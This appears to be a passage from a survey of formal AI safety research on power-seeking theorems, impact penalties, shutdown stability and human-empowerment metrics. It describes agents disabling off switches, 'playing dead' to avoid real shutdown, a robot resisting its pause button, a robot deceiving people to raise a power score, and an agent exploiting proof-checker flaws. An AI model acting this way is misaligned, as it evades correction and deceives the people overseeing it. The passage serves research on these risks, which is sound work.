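Suppose an agent is at a fork. Going left leads to a shutdown state it can never leave. Going right leads to a hall with three doors, and behind each door is a state where the agent can stay forever. The reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

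After going left, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward at every later step, whatever that reward is. That reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From the hall, the agent picks the best of three rewards and collects it forever. The largest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4, and going right is more POWER-seeking than going left.

Going right is also the better choice for most goals. A very patient agent can ignore the single step it spends in the hall, so it compares four lasting states. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four for a quarter of reward functions, so the other three quarters favour avoiding it.

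The two figures of 3/4 measure different things and match only because the rewards are uniform. Squaring every reward lowers the POWER of shutdown to 1/3 and that of the hall to 3/5. The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown remains 3/4, because squaring doesn't change which reward is largest. That share depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent cares only about the next step, it compares shutdown with the hall itself, and avoiding shutdown is better for only half of the reward functions.

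### Counting goals by swapping rewards

The main theorem doesn't need rewards to be uniformly distributed, because its proof is a counting argument. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 9 and the three rooms have rewards of 6, 4 and 1, so a patient agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the 9 with any of the other three numbers gives a reward function under which the agent prefers a room. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't, and no two reward functions share a counterpart. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour avoiding it.

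The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two groups of lasting outcomes, which are states or cycles of states in which the agent can remain. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller group into part of the larger one, and that neither group overlaps with the remaining options. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. These agents therefore tend not to end up in any one state. An agent that enters a shutdown state must stay there, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game at once, but thousands of other outcomes are available, so most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

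The action that seeks more POWER is sometimes worse for most goals, so the theorem isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The first state can reach everything the second can and more, but for most goals, going through it takes longer.

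This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, since the proof doesn't assume that the agent has an instinct for power. It is much weaker evidence about the AI systems that people build. "Most" gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Most random rearrangements of a cleaning robot's rewards would reward it for arbitrary patterns of dust, which customers wouldn't want. Turner and colleagues accept that developers know more than this equal weighting implies, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment that it can observe completely. Trained systems rarely meet these conditions, and Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents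 would seek power.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that:

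whenever P(A | θ) > P(B | θ), then P(B | φ·θ) > P(A | φ·θ)

Whenever a setting leads to A, the same rearrangement turns it into one that leads to B. If n different rearrangements do this, all of them give permissible settings, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This theorem shows that having many such rearrangements strengthens the tendency, which was an open question in the original paper.

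In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A player that maximises utility dies under two of them and survives under four. A player can also be retargetable without maximising anything. For example, a player that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only if the number is 1 is retargetable, and it survives under five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable.

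Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room, so most reward functions over those screens favour leaving. A learning algorithm shows this tendency only if it explores well enough to find the exit. DQN, an early algorithm, never left the room when rewarded for collecting items, so changing those rewards could not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because much of their usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many tasks.

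Turner and Tadepalli also give an example in which the result depends on whether we rearrange actions or outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five available actions. If the settings reward actions, four fifths of the settings favour some other action, and the player dies. If the settings reward outcomes, most of them favour survival. The theorem is correct in both cases, but only the second looks like power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful.

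The definition includes even agents with no goals. A player that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two times out of three under every setting, so it meets the definition. It "tends to seek power" only in the sense that most of the available outcomes leave it alive. People concerned about AI takeover worry about systems that would overcome obstacles to stay alive, which a random player would not do.

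To apply the result to advanced systems, we need to know how training turns rewards into behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" loosely. Turner has argued that rewards shape a network during training but don't necessarily become its goal. He and Tadepalli speculate that training gives an advanced agent internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals. If so, most reward settings might produce agents that seek power, but the theorem doesn't establish this hypothesis about training. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, which is arguably the normal situation for real systems.

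### POWER as a safety specification

To prove that an AI system doesn't seek power, a developer needs a rule that specifies a limit or baseline, and a range of goals. Without a limit or baseline, a rule such as "never take an action that seeks more POWER than another available action" would leave the agent only its least powerful option, which is often to shut down.

Changing the range of goals can reverse the result. If the only goal is being shut down, with a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 elsewhere, shutdown in the fork example has a POWER of 1 and the hall has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point out this sensitivity, and their theorem avoids it by comparing a range of goals with all its rearrangements. However, a verifier would need one particular range.

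POWER also depends on which states the modeller lists. Suppose the agent at the fork can leave one of four messages on its screen as it shuts down, and the modeller counts these as four different final states. Going left now has a POWER of 4/5, more than the 3/4 for going right, and four sevenths of reward functions favour shutdown. Intuitively, though, a choice of four farewell messages is not more power than a choice of three futures. The formula ranks it higher because every state gets an equally varied reward, so modellers would have to decide which differences between states are worth including.

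Many harmless actions raise POWER. A delivery robot that charges its battery before it knows the next address can reach more addresses afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic mapmaker that people would want to stop others from switching off. The original formula assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal, which implies that everyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a more realistic variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Under this variant, learning can also count as gaining power, as when an agent studies a map. Their example has five final states, two of which are extremely hard to find. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

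A takeover can also leave an agent's POWER almost unchanged. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 can seize control of a power station in one step and hand it back in one step. Seizing it raises the agent's POWER by at most 0.001. This makes some sense, because an agent that can take over a power station whenever it likes is already powerful, but it means that a rule against large increases in POWER would allow the takeover.

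The formula also doesn't distinguish power over people from power over things. People appear only in the transition probabilities, as part of the environment. Suppose an agent can acquire either the password to its operators' email or the master key to an empty warehouse. If both open up equally rich sets of states in the model, both give the same POWER. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. To settle that question, a specification would also have to measure what people can do.

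### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a practical remedy, attainable utility preservation (AUP), before Turner worked on the theorems. The agent pursues its main reward but receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The hope is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one, so developers can still correct a mistake in the main reward.

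Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the auxiliary goals, and let Q_i(s, a) be the best value the agent could get for goal i after taking action a in state s. Write ∅ for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by it prevents the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result.

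Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, with values of 6 and 4 if it does nothing. If it breaks a machine, the values become 3 and 4. The penalty is 3, or 0.3 after scaling. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses about 0.2 of its reward, so it will still break the machine for a main reward of 1. Suppose instead that its operators are about to switch it off, so the values are 1 and 1 if it does nothing. The robot could restore them to 6 and 4 by hiding. The penalty is then 5 + 3 = 8, or 4 after scaling, and the robot would lose about 2.7, so it would not hide for a reward of 1.

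AUP penalises increases as well as decreases because of the second case. Hiding improves the robot's prospects for both auxiliary goals, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero. However, using the absolute value also penalises an agent that already controls too much for handing any of it back. Nayebi's low-impact utility has the same form.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its off switch, respectively. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and in the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions with random values. The table includes relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach.

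| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP with lookahead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without lookahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
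| AUP, starting state as baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, never having acted as baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The last two rows show how the choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened without it, so it stops the pallet. If the baseline is a world in which it never acted, the agent continues to be penalized after rescuing the vase, because the vase would otherwise have broken. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Standard AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state.

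The agent without lookahead fails the off-switch test because its penalty compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it can still disable the switch. This problem matters outside grid worlds too. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, even though the agent runs forever if it disables the switch and shuts down if it doesn't. The same effect hid the seizure of the power station. Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent simulate several steps of doing nothing, so that it compares its prospects with those it would have after shutdown. But the agents with lookahead in this experiment had perfect models of their worlds.

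Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world, even though most random goals have nothing to do with crates or people. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a set of large random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

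AUP considers only the agent's own ability to achieve goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes this limitation and proposes that agents also consider their effects on others. If a robot locks a door that only people use, its own ability to pursue its goals may not change, in which case AUP does not penalize it. In the experiments, harm to the environment usually also reduced the agent's options, because the agent and everything around it shared a few grid squares.

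AUP also penalizes changes without forbidding them, so a large enough main reward can outweigh the penalty for any change. The penalty's strength, λ, must also be set correctly. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1. Overman and Bayati build on the same penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), but observe that the original method offers no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often violations occur. Turner writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

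### Whether acceptance of shutdown survives a change of setting

A narrower property is easier to specify. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, treat an agent as not seeking power if it doesn't resist shutdown. They reason that an agent that seeks power in other ways can do only limited damage if people can switch it off as soon as they notice. To apply this definition, the modeller names a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, such as being switched off, and checks whether the agent reaches one of them. This doesn't require specifying a range of goals.

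They then ask whether an agent that passes in testing will still pass after deployment in a slightly different setting. For highly capable agents, they consider every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. A setting is (N, ε)-safe if all such policies reach a safe state within N steps on average. Two settings are close if states in one have counterparts in the other with similar rewards and consequences. They prove that if one setting is (N, ε)-safe, any sufficiently close setting is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe. For example, if every agent within ε of the best shuts down within 100 steps on average in testing, every agent within ε/2 of the best will shut down within 101 steps on average in deployment, provided the two settings are close enough.

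The proof also requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Otherwise, the agent could "play dead". Suppose the new setting contains a state that looks like shutdown but lets the agent wake up with a probability of one in 10,000 at each step. The agent behaves exactly as in testing, then enters this state and stays there for 10,000 steps on average before it resumes its activities. Gunter and colleagues prove that adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the setting and still prevent every nearly optimal agent from ever reaching real shutdown. A verifier would therefore have to rule out every convincing imitation of shutdown, including any the agent might find for itself.

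Their second theorem applies to language models, which need not be optimal for any reward. A state is the model's internal numerical representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see, and an action is the next piece of text it produces. The relevant quantity is the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state. A tiny change in the setting can make this probability jump up but not down, and for small enough changes its fall per unit of change is less than

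(1 / (1 − λ₁)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ₁)) × (number of safe states)

where λ₁, which has nothing to do with the λ in AUP, is a number below 1 that is close to 1 when the agent can run for a long time before it shuts down. With one safe state and λ₁ = 0.9, the limit is 10 × 11 = 110. To be sure that the probability falls by no more than 1 percentage point, the change has to be smaller than about 0.0001. With λ₁ = 0.99, the limit is 10,100 and the change has to be about a hundred times smaller. The size of the change is itself a sum over all the states in the model, multiplied in part by the number of states, so for a language model it would be enormous even if each input changed only slightly. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful.

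The property is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a long time, do serious harm, and still count as safe if it shuts down in the end. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of random shutdown at every step makes any agent count as safe with N equal to a million. Gunter and colleagues suggest extending their results to Carey and Everitt's stricter definition, which requires the agent to shut down when asked.

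The second theorem is useful only if the model represents test inputs and real inputs in similar ways. This is harder to achieve with more capable models, because a model that gets better at telling a test from real use will represent the two more differently. That increases the measured distance between the two settings and weakens the guarantee. Developers can at least measure these representations directly, so they could detect this.

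## Human power as a quantity to protect

Limiting an AI system's power doesn't guarantee that people keep theirs, because measures such as POWER and AUP cover only what the agent can do. Some researchers therefore measure what people can do, and design AI systems to increase that quantity or at least not reduce it.

An assistant that increases people's power to act would not need to know what they want, just as someone who unlocks every door in a building helps almost everybody in it, whatever their plans. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this kind of assistant because systems that infer people's goals can fail when people act irrationally or when their real goal is not among those the system considers.

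### Counting distinguishable futures

The usual starting point is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is an action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions.

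Suppose a person has four buttons and each opens a different door. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With two buttons, she has 1 bit if the buttons are reliable and 0.53 bits if each opens the wrong door one time in ten.

The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to calculate empowerment. They do not describe how the agent behaves, as Salge, Glackin and Polani warn in their introduction, *Empowerment* (2013). Modellers must also choose which features of the future to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent cares about controlling. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control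 it believes it has. Someone who thinks all four buttons open the same door has 2 bits of objective empowerment but no subjective empowerment.

Empowerment can be high even when a person can't achieve anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can connect her controls either to the four goals or to a board of seven switches that affect none of them. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will therefore connect her controls to the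 board, and she will achieve none of her goals.

In another of their examples, a person chooses between two goals through an interface that delivers her choice 90 per cent of the time. If somebody swaps the wires and she keeps making the same choices, she never gets what she wants. Her empowerment is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap, because swapping two outcomes doesn't make them harder to tell apart.

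### The 2025 metric

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by the goals she could achieve. A goal is an event she might want, represented by a set of states. The list of goals must be broad enough for every possible history to satisfy at least one. The robot has no beliefs about which goal she has. For each goal g on the list, it estimates V(s, g), the probability that she would achieve g from state s if she tried, with later success discounted.

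This estimate depends on a model of how she makes decisions. She acts partly from habit and partly by choosing among her options. She is more likely to choose better options, but she sometimes makes mistakes. She has fixed expectations about other people, which reflect social norms. She also assumes that the robot may do the worst thing it has not committed itself to avoid. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

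The robot then combines the probabilities into her individual power:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals, and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the human might want either. If the robot does A at once, W is log₂(1² + 0²) = 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons and responds according to a secret plan, she has to guess, so W is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, and she makes no mistakes, W is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without labels.

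Allowing for mistakes also limits how many options the robot offers, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. Power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six, which gives her 1.1 bits of power. Two or twenty options would give her only about 0.6.

To combine the power of several people, the robot calculates

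U(s) = −(Σ 2^(−ξW(s)))^η

where the sum now runs over people. Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, so an extra bit counts for most when it goes to someone with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the penalties add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. Finally, the robot adds up U over time, with later values discounted. Setting η above 1 makes it prefer steady power to the same power in peaks and troughs.

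The robot maximises this total only "softly". It usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, in case the metric leaves out something important about power.

### What the robot does

Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in one small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach, and the robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

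This shows little more than that a program can compute the metric and learn from it. Unlocking a door also raises empowerment, the older metric, so the test gives no reason to prefer the new one. The grid had only one person in it, so the test could not show how the metric handles the distribution of power between people.

The other results come from mathematical analysis of simple cases. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. If the person gives the wrong order one time in ten and discounts each step by 1 per cent, the robot asks twice in the 2025 version. It asks only once in a later version, because that version also includes the delay before the first order takes effect.

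The results on shutdown are less reassuring. If the robot has both a pause button and a destroy button, it usually disables the destroy button, because a person who destroyed the robot would lose its help permanently. It may disable the pause button as well. The more useful the robot believes it is, the stronger its reason to resist shutdown. If a person has the equivalent of 100 options with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot in the later version leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. Heitzig and Potham describe their agent as corrigible, but it does not meet Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent have no incentive to prevent shutdown.

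### What the 2026 paper adds

In the first paper, Heitzig and Potham chose many of the formulas because they gave the robot good incentives. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of them from axioms. For individual power, the axioms include treating all goals alike, ignoring goals the person can't reach, and preferring reliable success to the same total chance of success spread over more goals. Together with a few others, these leave only the formula for W, apart from the value of ζ and the unit of measurement. The combined formulas become

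P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW(s))

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ]

P is the present power of everyone together and L is their long-term power. Six parameters carry value judgements:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γ_h, the person's discount factor | Goals that take longer to achieve count for more |
| γ, the robot's discount factor | People's future power counts for more |
| ζ | Reliable success counts for more than a wide range of uncertain goals |
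| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection |
| η | Steady power over time counts for more |
| ρ | Uncertainty about people's future power counts against an action more |

The axioms contain value judgements too. One of them requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave P unchanged.

The protection for a person's last choice is weaker than it looked in the two-person example. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for k other people, each starting with 1 bit, cannot justify reducing someone from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. If ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against gains for only one other person. With two others, the robot may take away someone's last choice if doing so raises both of the others above 2 bits. To protect one person against gains for eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

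Heitzig and Potham also admit that their robot might deceive people. The 2025 paper gives an example with two people who can each cooperate or defect:

| | Chance that the first person succeeds | Chance that the second person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first defects | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If their beliefs about each other are correct, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the penalties add up to 10 when the beliefs are correct (1 + 9) and about 3.6 when both are false, so the robot prefers the false beliefs. This is deception under the traditional definition. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what they actually do. They are not sure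 such side effects are undesirable, since the robot causes them only when doing so raises human power overall. That argument holds only if the metric includes everything that matters, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss something.

### Giving up power by choice

People often give up options on purpose. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an AI assistant to stop people from having children.

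The human power metric handles this badly. In the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. She has the equivalent of 100 options while awake and 1 in a coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if she is less than about one in a million likely to take it at any step. That may be sensible for such a pill, but the same formula applies to milder choices. Suppose an irreversible choice would leave her with 90 options instead of 100, and having the choice counts as one extra option. The robot offers it only if she is less than about 0.1 per cent likely to choose it at each step, so it withholds such choices from people who are likely to want them.

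As a possible remedy, the 2026 paper mentions weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. A robot that knew a couple wanted a child would then give far more weight to that goal than to holidays. But the robot would have to infer people's goals, which this approach was meant to avoid.

### Conflicts between people

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that nobody else can use them. They measure the damage to a bystander as

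D = J(reference policy) − J(assistant's policy)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over time. They calculate empowerment from the actions people actually take, not from the best possible distribution, so someone who always does the same thing scores zero even if she has other options.

They tested assistants in randomly generated 5 × 5 grid worlds, where boxes could block the user or the bystander. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

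| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant in the last row froze the bystander so often because it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

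The results depend on the reference policy, which is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box that the assistant never moves. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. If the reference assistant did nothing, leaving the box alone would count as harmless.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They note that there is no correct way to weight the two people. Heitzig and Potham's formula sets the weighting once somebody has chosen ξ, but choosing ξ means deciding whose power matters more.

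### When the AI system gains the most

A robot can raise everyone's power and still end up with more than anyone else. In an example from the 2025 paper, only the robot can open a series of boxes. Each box contains switches that control different parts of the world, and most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. The robot opens a box, gives the person the switches she can use, and opens the next. If each box has ten switches and she can read the labels on three, then after five boxes she has 15 switches and the robot has 35. A research system that makes discoveries too complicated for people to understand would be in a similar position.

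Her power rises with every box, so a rule that human power must not fall would allow all of this. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people don't lose power. But the metric uses the robot's expected behaviour to calculate what she can achieve, so the robot's ability to take everything back doesn't lower her measured power. If the robot's behaviour changed or the prediction was wrong, her 15 switches might be useless.

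As a partial safeguard, the 2026 paper suggests that the robot assume some chance at each step that it will break down or start working to reduce human power. The robot would then have a reason to avoid making people depend on it or collecting switches that would be dangerous if it turned against them. Somebody would have to choose the probability, and a system already working against people would have no reason to keep making this assumption.

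### A lower bound instead of an objective

A developer could instead let the AI system pursue an ordinary task, provided that human power stays above some level. Once the system meets this bound, it gains nothing by increasing human power further. In the game with two people, a robot that maximises human power deceives them whenever doing so increases that power, but a robot that only has to meet the bound has a reason to deceive them only if the honest outcome would leave human power below it.

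The 2026 paper gives a possible rule. The robot may take an action only if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ)

where s is the present state and s′ is the next one. The right-hand side is the penalty if everyone's combined power stayed at its present level for ever.

Suppose one person has eight options, or 3 bits. If ξ, η and ρ are 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is (1/8)/0.1 = 1.25. The rule forbids an action that permanently halves her options, because the penalty is 2.5. It allows one that halves them for one step and then gives her 16 for good, which has a penalty of 0.81. But it also allows a gamble with a 94 per cent chance of permanently giving her 16 options and a 6 per cent chance of permanently leaving her only one, since the penalty is 0.94 × 0.625 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.19. Raising η to 2 reduces the largest chance of that loss that the rule allows from nearly 7 per cent to about 1 per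 cent.

The limit also changes with the person's present power. If the gamble fails, the rule doesn't require the robot to restore what she lost, because the new limit starts from her reduced power. Heitzig and Potham mention a stricter rule, under which long-term power must never fall below its starting value, but they warn that it may be impossible to meet. If a storm is about to destroy the only bridge to an island and the robot can't prevent it, every action breaks the stricter rule. The rule could instead compare each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This avoids the difficulty but brings back the problem of choosing a default.

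P combines everyone's power, so one person's gain can still offset another's loss. A separate lower bound for each person would prevent this, but if two people want the same meeting room, giving it to either could push the other below their bound.

A system could also meet any of these bounds by exploiting the list of goals. Suppose a person can do four different things, which gives her 2 bits of power. If the system takes away three of them and offers the fourth in eight colours, and the list counts each colour as a separate goal, her power rises to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion, and the 2026 paper suggests avoiding a separate list by treating every possible state as a goal. But the colours would still count whenever the world model included them, and the 2025 paper rejected single states as goals partly because the results change when modellers describe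 the world in more detail.

A proof that a system respects the bound would also need an accurate model of how people pursue goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more modest measure that developers can calculate after deployment. They use a system's logs to estimate how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal picked at random. These two rates give a lower bound on how much information the outcomes provide about what users wanted. With four goals and one satisfied each time, the bound is 0.96 bits if users succeed 80 per cent of the time and 0.21 bits if they succeed half the time. But it rises to 0.42 bits if they never succeed, because consistent failure also provides information about what they wanted. Developers would therefore have to check the success rate as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the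 bound as "a measurement, not a training signal".

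## Checking the definitions on a trained AI system

Every definition so far applies to a model with named variables, such as a message, a decision or a button. A trained neural network turns text or images into more text using billions of numbers, none of which is labeled as one of these variables. Proving that a network never deceives people, for example, requires a link between the definition and the network, a limit on the model's error, and a computation that finishes.

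Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the specification forbids it to report a pass after failing its self-test. Someone has to decide which of the network's outputs count as reporting a pass. "All tests passed" clearly does, but "no new problems today" might not. A second network could classify the outputs, but then a proof that the system meets the specification would cover only the outputs that the second network classifies as a pass. Someone also has to define what the specification's variables refer to. If one stands for harm to a patient, that means deciding which events in the hospital it covers and how to detect them.

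Showing that a model meets the limit on error takes a lot of testing. Under the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, a 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. To show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence, developers would need to compare the model with reality about 300,000 times without finding an error. The result would hold only while conditions stayed the same.

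The computation may be impossible in practice. The program that checks small games for deception tries every setting, but a message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Even deciding whether one event was harmful can take exponential time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem that no single procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems if it must always be right, always reach an answer and finish in a reasonable time. For a fixed finite system, the question has an answer, but finding it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. These results don't rule out a proof about one particular system, especially if engineers designed it to be easy to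 verify, but nobody designs large neural networks that way.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that even a finished proof uses no recorded fact about the system's behaviour, because it is pure mathematics about a model of how the system runs. The proof also relies on the proof assistant's software and on the consistency of the theory behind it, which that theory can't itself prove. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more flaws that could have let false proofs through. AI systems had found them in adversarial testing, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways.

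### Reading beliefs and intentions from a network

Deception is the hardest of the four concepts to link to a network because its definition refers to what the network believes and intends. Researchers can look for beliefs in the network's behaviour or internal activity.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recommends the behavioural test of belief for algorithmic systems because the test avoids claims about their minds. But the test detects no belief when a system successfully hides what it has observed, as with the weak signaller in the war game.

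Researchers usually examine a network's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. They record the activity while the network processes statements they know to be true or false, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They then apply the probe to the network's own statements. If it classifies one as false, the network may be lying.

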